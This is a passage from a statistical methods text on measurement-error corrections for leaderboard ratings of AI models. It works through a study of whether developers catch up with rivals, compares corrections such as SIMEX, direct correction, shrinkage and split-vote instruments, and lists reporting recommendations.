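The ratings come from Arena's released history of its published leaderboards. Raman and colleagues used the months from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations, and eight categories of prompt, such as coding, maths and creative writing. They counted a release event whenever a developer's top-rated model changed. Twelve developers had at least four events in which the new model had been out for at least 56 days, long enough for its rating to settle. Those developers had 106 events, which gives 848 observations across the eight categories.

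For each observation they calculated

improvement = new model's rating − old model's rating,

gap = best rival's rating − old model's rating.

The best rival is the model from another developer that was rated highest in that category just before the change. The study then regressed the improvement on the gap, with separate constants, called fixed effects, for every developer in every category and for every category in every quarter. These remove the effects of a developer's lasting weakness in a category, such as English prompts, and of general progress in a category during a quarter.

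The corrected slope was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117. A gap 10 points wider than usual therefore goes with 4.8 points more improvement. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

### One error in both variables

Suppose a developer's old and new models both have a true coding rating of 1400, and the best rival is at 1450. The true gap is 50 points and the true improvement is zero. If noise puts the old model's rating at 1390, the measured gap is 60 and the measured improvement is 10. At 1410, they are 40 and −10. Plotting improvement against gap then gives a line with a slope of 1, caused entirely by noise in the old model's rating.

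Luck in the rival's rating changes the gap and leaves the improvement alone, so it pulls the slope toward zero in the usual way. The uncorrected slope is then a weighted average of three slopes. With β for the true slope, V for the variance of the true gaps, and v_old and v_rival for the error variances of the two ratings,

expected slope = (β × V + 1 × v_old + 0 × v_rival) / (V + v_old + v_rival).

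If the two error variances are equal, the noise on its own has a slope of ½, so it pulls the estimated slope toward ½ whether the true slope is higher or lower.

Economists have the same problem when they ask whether poor regions grow faster than rich ones. If a region's initial income is measured too low, its later growth will appear too high by the same amount. *Measuring growth and convergence at the mesoscale* (2026) notes that this biases the estimate toward convergence, and that the bias is larger for smaller areas because their data are noisier.

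### The correction, and why it changed so little

Raman and colleagues subtract the expected contribution of the noise from the top and the bottom of the slope. Apart from an adjustment for the number of fixed effects, their estimator is

corrected slope = (Cov(gap, improvement) − v_old) / (Var(gap) − v_old − v_rival),

where the covariance and variance are those of the measured values after the fixed effects have removed their part. For v_old and v_rival they use averages of the variances that Arena publishes.

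They attribute the small change to true gaps that vary much more than the noise. That may be correct, but the small change doesn't show it. Rearranging the formula gives

uncorrected slope − corrected slope = (v_old − β × (v_old + v_rival)) / Var(gap),

with β now standing for the corrected slope. When β is 0.48 and the two variances are equal, the top of this fraction is only 0.04 × v_old. The two biases almost cancel, however large they are. The amount of noise that would produce a change of 0.007 therefore depends heavily on how the two variances compare:

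| Rival's error variance, relative to the old model's | Share of the variance in measured gaps that is noise |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1.3% |
| Half as large | 3.8% |
| Equal | about 35% |

Raman and colleagues had the published variances, so they could have settled the matter by reporting them next to the variance of the gaps.

The cancellation makes the headline slope fairly safe from mistakes about the overall amount of noise, but it does not protect estimates further from ½. The slope was 0.849 for releases in 2026, against 0.455 for 2025. It was 0.949 when the regression included a constant for each release event, so that it compared only categories within one release. If each rating's error makes up 10 per cent of the variance in the gaps, the correction changes a slope of 0.48 by 0.004, one of 0.849 by 0.07 and one of 0.949 by 0.09. The two larger estimates therefore depend on the published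 variances being about right.

### A test on 116,257 battles

The leaderboard history contains only ratings, so Raman and colleagues couldn't refit it from separate halves of the votes. Instead, they took 116,257 battles from April to July 2025, split them in half at random, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each half. They treated an AI model's rating in one half as the old rating and its rating in the other half as the new one. Each AI model is the same in both halves, so the true improvement is zero and any slope on the gap is false.

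Over 20 splits, the false slope averaged 0.099, with a reported error of 0.038. The correction formula predicted 0.139. Both are well below 0.48, which is good evidence that luck in the votes did not create the whole catch-up effect. The battles cover only three of the eight categories, plus the overall rating, so the test roughly measures the bias but does not provide a new estimate of the slope.

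Noise adds a false slope but also shrinks the true one, which is called attenuation. Subtracting 0.099 from 0.487 to get a true slope of 0.39 would therefore overcorrect, because the test measures only the false slope, in a case where nothing improves. With a true slope near ½, attenuation offsets most of the false slope. If the leaderboard gaps were as noisy as those in the test and the two error variances were equal, the corrected slope would be 0.48.

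The difference between 0.099 and 0.139 is about as large as the reported error, so it could be chance. The correction also assumes that rating errors are independent across models, which is not strictly true of ratings from one joint fit. If the errors of the old model and its rival have a covariance c, the false slope is

(v_old − c) / Var(gap).

The covariance c would have to be 29 per cent of v_old to bring 0.139 down to 0.099. Shared opponents or a distant anchor can produce a covariance of that size, but it would be surprising in a large pool where most models are compared with each other. Inaccurate published variances could also contribute, and the published results don't separate these explanations.

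Splitting by battle also hides the noise from people who vote several times. LMArena (2025) describes a public set of battles from the same months, and about 30 per cent of the votes in that set were not the first in their session. A session is usually one person asking about one topic. The data identify the sessions, so a researcher could split by session instead and check whether the false slope grows.

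### A rival that everyone shares

The independence assumption may matter more in the main regression. In a given category and quarter, most developers trail the same leader. An error in the leader's rating then widens or narrows all their gaps by nearly the same amount, and the constant for that category and quarter absorbs it. But the correction subtracts v_rival from the variance of the gaps as if each developer had a different rival with an independent rating error.

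If the fixed effects absorbed all of the rival's error, the right correction would subtract only v_old from the denominator. If v_old is again 10 per cent of the variance in the measured gaps, the corrected slope would be (0.487 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.43, instead of 0.48. The true figure is probably between the two, because the leader can change within a quarter and its rating moves as votes come in. Even a slope of 0.43 would be more than three standard errors above zero.

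Raman and colleagues also measured the gap to the second-best rival, which gave 0.485, and to the average of the top three, which gave 0.521. These results make it unlikely that one overrated leader produced the effect, but these rivals are also largely the same for all developers.

### Why ordinary SIMEX would make it worse

A researcher who ran standard SIMEX on these data would add noise to the gaps and leave the improvements as they are. The added noise imitates attenuation but not the error that the gap shares with the improvement. As the noise grows, the slope falls, and extrapolating back to zero noise gives

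β + v_old / V,

which is always above the true slope. The correction removes the bias that pulled the slope down and magnifies the one that pushed it up.

Adding separate noise to the improvements doesn't help, because noise in an outcome leaves the average slope unchanged. The simulated error has to enter both variables together. Holcomb (1999), in *Regression with covariates and outcome calculated from a common set of variables*, used SIMEX for this situation in medical research, where it is known as coupled error. For arena ratings, the procedure is:

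1. Draw a random error for every rating, with variance ζ times that rating's error variance.
2. Add the errors to the ratings.
3. Recalculate both the gap and the improvement from the noisier ratings.
4. Refit the regression with its fixed effects, average over many draws, and extrapolate to ζ = −1 as usual.

The next table compares the two versions, assuming that errors are independent, each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the true gaps have a variance of 200 after accounting for the fixed effects, and the extrapolant is exact.

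| Method | True slope 0.48 | True slope 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.484 | 0.100 |
| SIMEX, noise added to the gap only | 0.605 | 0.125 |
| SIMEX, noise added to each rating | 0.480 | 0.000 |

When the true slope is zero, the averages in the last row's simulations rise with ζ, from 0.100 to 0.214 at ζ = 2. The curve is a rational function plus a constant. A quadratic would give 0.015 instead of zero.

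Simulating each rating also accounts for the error shared by gaps measured against the same leader, provided that the leader gets one draw for all of them. The fixed effects then absorb the simulated error to the same extent as the real one. A model that is new in one event and old in the next needs correlated draws in both, because its two ratings are based on many of the same votes. One vote can also count toward several categories, so errors should be correlated across categories too. The leaderboard history gives variances but no covariances, so a researcher would have to estimate the covariances from battle data or try several values.

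Shaw and Shepherd point out that very few people have applied SIMEX to errors in several variables, and that it is unclear how closely the simulation needs to reproduce the covariance between the errors. In this study the covariance is essential, since leaving it out changes the result from 0.48 to 0.605. Adding noise to both sides of a regression, which Holcomb called *double SIMEX*, has worked in simulations of medical data. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* (Guolo, 2021) compares several corrections for trials in which patients' risk without treatment helps to predict their risk with it. The SIMEX version did reasonably well in every scenario and never failed to converge.

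Guolo also avoids part of the problem by regressing the risk with treatment on the risk without it. Regressing the treatment's effect on the risk without treatment would put the same error on both sides. Similarly, the study of AI developers could predict the new model's rating from the old model's rating and the rival's rating as separate predictors. The old model's error would then affect only a predictor. It would still shrink that predictor's coefficient, making developers seem to catch up too fast, but a correction for noisy predictors can handle this ordinary attenuation.

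### Catching up with the leader or returning to normal

Raman and colleagues ran a regression of this kind. If developers responded to the gap itself, with a slope of 0.48, the coefficient should be 0.52 on the old model's rating and 0.48 on the rival's. The estimates were 0.363 for the old model and −0.078 for the rival, with a standard error of 0.116 on the rival's. Noise could shrink the rival's coefficient, but it is unlikely to have moved it from 0.48 to below zero. Developers improved more where their own old model was weak, and there was no sign that a stronger rival made them improve more.

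Even with perfect ratings, the same pattern would appear if some weaknesses were temporary. If each new model's coding strength varied at random around its developer's norm, after allowing for general progress, an unusually weak model would tend to have a better successor even if the developer ignored the leaderboard. The slope would then be 1. A slope of 0.48 means that about half of an unusual weakness disappears with the next release. A noise correction cannot show whether competition is the reason, and Raman and colleagues say their data do not establish that leaderboards cause the pattern.

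Because of the fixed effects, the slope also describes how a developer returns to its own usual position, not to the leader's. A developer that is normally 60 points behind in coding and slips to 80 points behind may recover half of the extra 20 points and stay behind indefinitely. Some advantages lasted. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were on the same side of average in every quarter.

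Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, show how much this distinction matters for economic growth. Using data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, they estimate that countries close only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of the distance to a common income level each year. With fixed effects for each country, the estimate rises to about 3 per cent. If the model allows each country its own long-run path, the estimate is about 11 per cent, but this measures how fast countries return to their own paths and is little evidence of poor countries catching up with rich ones.

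Fixed effects can also bias the slope. *A Monte Carlo Study of Growth Regressions* (Hauk and Wacziarg, 2004) found in simulations with noisy data that fixed effects greatly overstate the speed of convergence, because they remove the real, lasting differences between countries and keep the short-lived errors. Raman and colleagues' formula accounts for this as long as its noise variances are right.

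The correction does not allow for the small number of releases. The 12 developers had about nine events each, and a developer's average over nine events includes the same ups and downs that the regression is meant to explain. This makes reversals look stronger than they are, even without any noise in the ratings. By the usual approximation for short panels, a true slope of 0.25 would come out at about 0.48 if most of the variation in gaps comes from the developers' own models. There is also a bias in the other direction, since Pesaran and Smith show that fixed effects understate convergence when countries have different long-run growth rates, and AI developers may well differ in the same way. Collecting more votes would not reduce either bias.

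### The narrowing field

Raman and colleagues also looked at the gaps directly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the leader to the 10th-ranked model, averaged over the categories, fell by 53 per cent. The distance to the 20th fell by 61 per cent and to the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold.

These gaps need a different noise correction from the slope, because the leader's score is too high on average. If the ratings became more precise over the two years, that excess shrank, and the gaps narrowed a little even without any real catching up. But noise is far too small to explain halving a wide gap. If the distance to tenth place fell from 60 points to 28, noise would have to account for 32 of the original 60 points. Among ten equally good models with standard errors of 5, the distance from first to last averages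 only 15.

The growth of the leaderboard explains more of the declines. With more models in the pool, the 50th-ranked one is closer to the top even if the spread of quality is unchanged. Bakshi and colleagues studied Arena votes up to August 2024, which covered 129 models, while the present study has 422. If both pools followed the same bell curve, the three distances would shrink by about 15, 17 and 22 per cent. These declines are roughly a third of the reported ones and follow the same order, with the largest for 50th place. Newcomers would also increase the number of developers near the top.

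A compressed rating scale, which random voting can cause, could account for some of the rest. It would also raise the catch-up slope, because the old model's rating is taken before the release and the new model's at least 56 days after. If every gap shrank by 5 per cent between the two ratings, a developer that trailed by 100 points and released an identical model would appear to gain 5 points on the leader, which adds 0.05 to the slope. A noise correction would not remove this effect, but the gaps among bridging models could reveal it.

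## Other corrections and how to choose among them

Raman and colleagues corrected their slope with one line of arithmetic, without simulation. This is usually possible in a linear regression, and often better than SIMEX. SIMEX is more useful in logistic regressions, or when the noise is easier to simulate than to describe with a formula.

### The direct correction

With W for the measured gap and Y for the outcome, the direct correction is the formula already given for ratings of unequal precision:

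corrected slope = Cov(Y, W) / (Var(W) − average noise variance).

The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. If the researcher has exact covariates such as release dates, Chen, Gu and Kwon, the economists who studied teacher ratings, advise removing the covariates' linear effect from both Y and W and applying the formula to what is left. If she has several noisy predictors, she subtracts a table of noise variances and covariances. *A Linear Errors-in-Variables Model with Unknown Heteroscedastic Measurement Errors* (2023) gives each observation its own noise table and estimates it from differences between repeated measurements.

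In the February 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can be more precise than this one without stronger assumptions, for instance that a rating's standard error is unrelated to the model's quality or the outcome. Any well-behaved estimator that stays correct under the same conditions gives practically the same answer in large samples.

The formula breaks down when the denominator is close to zero. In the frontier illustration the denominator should be 74 − 25 = 49, but with only fifteen models the measured variance can be far from 74. If the measured variance is 30, the denominator is 5, and the correction multiplies the slope by six. If it is below 25, the corrected slope has the wrong sign. With bell-shaped ratings and noise, this happens in about one study in 90. With standard errors of 7 points instead of 5, it would happen in about one in 15.

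Tsukuma (2018), in *Estimation in a simple linear regression model with measurement error*, points out that the direct correction has no finite average over repeated studies, because a few of them produce enormous values. One remedy is to write the correction as a series. If k is the noise variance divided by the measured variance, the direct correction multiplies the slope by

1 / (1 − k) = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

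and the researcher can stop after a few terms. In the frontier illustration k is 0.34. Stopping at k² gives a factor of 1.45 instead of the full 1.51. In the unlucky sample with a variance of 30, it gives 2.5 instead of 6. Tsukuma makes the terms slightly smaller and proves that each one then reduces the bias, up to a number of terms that depends on the sample size. The price is a correction that usually falls a little short.

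As in the earlier release-date example, covariates remove true variation and leave the noise, which brings the denominator closer to zero. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) shows that attenuation in regressions with many fixed effects depends on the reliability that remains within the groups. Suppose 35 of the 49 units of true variance in the frontier illustration are differences between developers. Adding a constant for each developer leaves only 14 units of true variance, while the noise stays at 25, so the reliability ratio drops from 0.66 to 0.36. This is a good reason to calculate the denominator after adding the covariates and before looking at the slope.

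### Regressing on shrunken ratings

Regressing on shrunken ratings works only when the shrunken ratings are good predictions of the true ones and the precision of a rating is unrelated to the outcome once the true rating is known.

Chen and colleagues compared the shrinkage method with the direct correction in simulations modelled on estimates of economic mobility for 10,058 American neighbourhoods. Even in a setting where the standard errors had only a weak effect on the outcome, the shrinkage method's average squared error was about 78 times that of the direct correction. The ratio is so high partly because chance errors are tiny with 10,058 observations, so even a modest bias accounts for most of the squared error. The ratio would be much smaller in a study of fifteen models.

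They also studied 4,615 American patent examiners to see whether patents from lenient examiners receive more citations. They measured leniency by the change in a patent's number of claims. The slope was 2.9 without correction, 5.7 with the shrinkage method and 4.3 with the direct correction. The examiners' standard errors also predicted citations, which suggests that the condition fails. The standard errors didn't predict lawsuits by firms that buy up patents, and for that outcome the two methods nearly agreed. But the direct estimate for citations had a standard error of 2.2, so this example alone doesn't prove that shrinkage overcorrected.

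Arenas probably violate the condition as well, judging by how they collect votes, though none of this work tested it on arena data. New models are often stronger than old ones and have had less time to collect votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, an older set of rules, gave a new model five times the usual chance of appearing until it had 3,000 votes, which narrows the difference in votes but doesn't remove it. Precision may also depend on the developer. According to Willison's summary of the critique by Singh and colleagues, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in far more contests than others.

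Suppose half the models in a study are established, with standard errors of 1.5 points, and half are new, with standard errors of 14. (Arena reported a margin of ±27 for a model in a private test, which implies a standard error of about 14.) True ratings have a standard deviation of 7 within each group, and the new models are 20 points stronger on average. Shrinking every rating toward the common average lowers the new models' ratings much more than it raises the established models' ratings, so the distance between the groups falls from 20 points to 14. The estimated slope is then 8 per cent too steep, even if only the true rating affects time saved.

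Shrinking each group toward its own average removes that bias. Another bias appears if new models also come with better tools. If the tools alone save an extra minute, a regression on true ratings would give a slope of 0.064 minutes per point, which includes part of the tools' effect, while the regression on shrunken ratings gives 0.069. In both cases, the direct correction gives the same slope as true ratings would if the sample is large.

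A quick check is to regress the outcome on the logarithm of the ratings' standard errors. A clear relation between the two is a reason to prefer the direct correction.

### Instruments from split votes

With the individual votes, the researcher can do without a noise variance. She fits ratings A and B to random halves of the votes, as in any split-half refit, and calculates

corrected slope = Cov(Y, gap from B) / Cov(gap from A, gap from B).

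The two halves share the true gap but not the noise, so the denominator estimates the variance of the true gaps. Economists call B an instrument for A. Swapping A and B gives a second estimate, and she can average both estimates over many random splits.

Splitting by voter is again better than splitting by vote, but it isn't always possible. The public Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used include each vote's time, language and type of task, but not who voted.

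Instruments also work badly in a narrow field. A common rule of thumb requires an F-statistic above 10, where F measures how strongly one half predicts the other. Jerzak and Jessee had an F above 130 in every split of their political knowledge questions because they had 3,059 respondents. In the frontier illustration, the halves correlate at 0.495, which gives an F of about 4 with fifteen models. With an F that low, the denominator can come close to zero, as it does in the direct correction.

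Jerzak and Jessee warn that the usual instrument formula overcorrects when the analyst has standardised the scores, or rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1. Noise spreads out the scores from each half, so one standard deviation of measured ratings covers more points than one of true ratings. In the frontier illustration, the measured standard deviation is 9.9 points and the true one is 7. The effect of one true standard deviation is 0.03 × 7 = 0.21 minutes, but the usual formula gives 0.03 × 9.9 = 0.30. Multiplying this by 0.70, the square root of the correlation between the halves, brings it back to 0.21. In the voting example, the usual formula gave 1.27 and the adjusted one 0.62. The adjustment does not apply when the analyst keeps the gaps in rating points.

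Chen and colleagues describe two methods related to this one. The first applies when a score is a plain average, such as the mean result of a teacher's students. It uses the average of the other students' results as the instrument for each student's result, and gives exactly the same answer as the direct correction. Bradley–Terry ratings aren't plain averages, so refitting on halves is the closest equivalent. The second method needs only ratings and standard errors. It creates two artificial measurements from each rating, one by adding a random number and the other by subtracting the same number. If the random numbers have the same variance as the noise and the noise is bell-shaped, the two measurements have independent errors. Because this requires knowing the noise variance, the method has little advantage over the direct correction.

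### Why averaging over draws makes the bias worse

Averaging slopes over random draws of the ratings deepens the attenuation, as in the voting example. A bootstrap refit contains the noise of the original ratings plus about as much again, so the average slope is

true slope × Var(true gap) / (Var(true gap) + 2 × Var(noise)).

In the frontier illustration this is 0.015, compared with 0.020 for the uncorrected slope and 0.030 for the true one.

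Posterior means from a Bayesian model can give the right linear slope, as explained earlier, but random draws scatter each rating around its posterior mean and bring the attenuation back. V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are, publishes sets of such draws for use in later regressions. Jerzak and Jessee attribute the problem to drawing the ratings without using the outcome, which also contains information about them. The imputation method that Shaw and Shepherd recommend for errors in medical records avoids this by including the outcome when it fills in the true values, but it needs a subset of records whose true values are known.

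The averaged slope is still useful, because it is what SIMEX would produce at a multiplier of 1. In a linear regression with one predictor, the reciprocals of the slopes rise in equal steps, so

1 / corrected slope = 2 / uncorrected slope − 1 / averaged slope.

With 0.020 and 0.015, the right-hand side is 100 − 66.7 = 33.3, and the corrected slope is 0.030.

### Regression calibration

Regression calibration regresses the outcome on best guesses of the true gaps. In a linear regression, it gives the same slope as the direct correction if the noise variance is known and the guesses use all the predictors. In a logistic regression, it is an approximation, which Shaw and Shepherd describe as very stable and often good when effects and noise are moderate.

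Regression calibration is especially convenient for a researcher who has a second set of votes. She regresses the gaps from the new votes on the published gaps and the covariates, then uses the fitted values in her main regression. She doesn't need to know whether the published ratings have classical or Berkson error, because the first regression estimates how far to shrink the gaps. But the new votes have to measure the same thing as the published ratings, so a different pool of voters or prompts could bias the result.

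Nab and Groenwold compared regression calibration with SIMEX in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. They simulated studies of blood pressure and kidney function, varying the noise, the sample size and the strength of the relation, with 5,000 data sets for each scenario. They gave both methods good estimates of the noise variance.

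| Result | Regression calibration | SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Median bias across scenarios | 1.4% | −12.8% |
| Median squared error | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Median share of 95% intervals that contained the true slope | 95% | 92% |

The share for SIMEX fell to 53 per cent with 10,000 observations, because the intervals became narrower around a slope that was still too small.

Most of that bias seems to come from the extrapolant. The standard scenario in the comparison has a reliability ratio of 0.625. With the usual five multipliers, a quadratic should recover 87 per cent of the true slope, and the 13 per cent shortfall almost exactly matches the bias in the simulation. The rational curve would have removed it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against SIMEX with a quadratic when the noise is large, but weak evidence against SIMEX in general. SIMEX had the smaller squared error when reliability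 was only 0.2, because a partial correction varies less from sample to sample.

Nab and Groenwold found another drawback of SIMEX when they tried many assumed noise variances on data from pregnant women. The regression calibration estimates rose steadily with the assumed variance, from 1.75 to 2.38. The SIMEX estimates, which used 100 simulations per multiplier, showed no clear pattern because random simulation error hid it. Using many more simulations, and the same random numbers for every assumed variance, should make the pattern visible.

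Neither method fixes the errors that arise when a study sorts models by a rating threshold. For example, a study might ask whether "frontier models", defined as those with a true rating above 1500, save more time than the rest. Using measured or shrunken ratings to decide which models are above 1500 misclassifies some of them. Chen and colleagues show that the effect of such a category is extremely hard to estimate without strong assumptions. In their simulations, a flexible method gave widely scattered estimates even with 10,058 observations. It is better to keep the gap as a continuous predictor.

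### Fitting the votes directly

When the outcome is itself a vote or a game result, the researcher can avoid estimated ratings as predictors altogether. She puts the other variables into the Bradley–Terry model and fits everything at once:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in some feature).

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) estimates how presentation affects votes in Compar:IA, a French arena, after allowing for stable differences in strength. Much like Arena's style control, its regression includes a variable for each difference in presentation between the two answers. It also caps extreme differences so that a few odd contests don't dominate the estimate. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents on data analysis, uses the same kind of regression to adjust for the position of an answer and to study which features of a report voters prefer.

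Pav could in principle have valued chess pieces this way, by estimating a strength for each player in the same regression as the piece counts. He would have had to estimate a huge number of strengths, many from few games, and let them change over time. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) works out the theory for fits in which the number of competitors grows. The noise correction changed Pav's piece values so little that estimating all those strengths might not have been worth the effort.

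A feature that never changes for a given model, such as its price or release date, needs different treatment. If every model has its own freely estimated strength, that strength absorbs the feature's effect. BradleyTerry2's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a free software package, instead uses

strength = c × feature + U,

where U is a random amount for each competitor that the feature doesn't explain. The guide's example is fights between male flat lizards. Longer lizards won somewhat more often, but the lizards also differed a great deal for other reasons. An earlier analysis had left out U and reported standard errors that were too small. An arena study would have the same problem on a larger scale, since a million votes on twenty models still provide only twenty release dates.

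Voter characteristics can be included only as interactions with the AI models being compared. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, explains that a judge's age, for example, cancels out on its own because it is the same for both options. In her data, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, and those who knew Italian were much more likely to choose Milan. A prompt's language could enter an arena model in the same way.

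If the outcome is something else, such as minutes saved, the researcher can link two equations through the same unknown strengths:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

minutes saved by A over B = a + b × (strength of A − strength of B) + e.

Joint estimation fits the model of the votes and the equation for the minutes at once, usually with a Bayesian program. The votes determine how uncertain each strength is and how the errors vary together, and the estimate of b accounts for both. Multiplying b by 0.00576 converts it to minutes per rating point. Jerzak and Jessee call joint estimation the most principled approach and use it as their benchmark. It requires the votes, a full model of both parts and a lot of computing. It also lets the minutes influence the strengths, so a mistake in the minutes equation can distort the ratings. In Jerzak and Jessee's simulations, based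 on a survey of 38,851 Americans, the much simpler split-half correction performed almost as well.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes classical error that the gap doesn't share with the outcome.

| Data available | Linear regression | Logistic regression on a separate outcome | The votes or games are the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | Direct correction with noise from split halves, or a split-sample instrument | SIMEX with noise from refits, or joint estimation | Put the covariates into the Bradley–Terry model |
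| Ratings with standard errors | Direct correction | SIMEX, or regression calibration if effect and noise are modest | SIMEX, with ratings from before the contests |
| Ratings alone | Direct correction over a range of assumed noise variances | SIMEX over the same range | SIMEX over the same range |

If Elo ratings have settled, the researcher can use the step size K to estimate the noise variance missing from the last row. If the ratings are posterior means, as in Glicko, the linear slope may need no correction. If the gap and the outcome share a rating, as in the catch-up study, the researcher also has to subtract the covariance due to their shared noise from the numerator of the direct correction.

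Some methods use the shape of the data, such as how lopsided the measured values are, instead of a noise variance. *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* (2018) tests two of them, and each does better in some settings. Such methods need many observations and true values that don't follow a bell curve, so they are unlikely to help with a few dozen AI models.

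### What a paper should report

Readers can check or redo a correction only if they know what went into it. Since the variance of a gap also depends on the error covariance, Cattelan recommends publishing the whole covariance matrix or, if that is too large, quasi-standard errors. Each competitor has one quasi-standard error, chosen so that adding the squares for any two competitors gives roughly the variance of the gap between them. In the university data, the ordinary standard errors for St. Gallen and Milan were 0.043 and 0.044. Combining these without the covariance gives a standard error of 0.062 for the difference, but the correct value is 0.043, which is what the quasi-standard errors of 0.030 and 0.031 give.

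A paper that uses rating gaps as a predictor should report:

- the date of the leaderboard snapshot and the scoring rules then in force, since sites revise both. In late 2026, for example, Arena redefined how it scores agents' use of the command line and announced recalculated scores for its public data
- how the site calculates the ratings, and on which scale
- the number of different models, as well as the numbers of pairs and votes
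- the noise variance of the gaps and its source, next to the variance of the measured gaps after the covariates have removed their part
- whether any votes went into both the ratings and the outcome, and whether the ratings' standard errors predict the outcome
- the uncorrected slope beside the corrected one and, for SIMEX, the extrapolant and the number of simulations
- a standard error from resampling models or model families and repeating the whole correction each time
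- the corrected slope for a noise variance somewhat smaller and somewhat larger than the best estimate.
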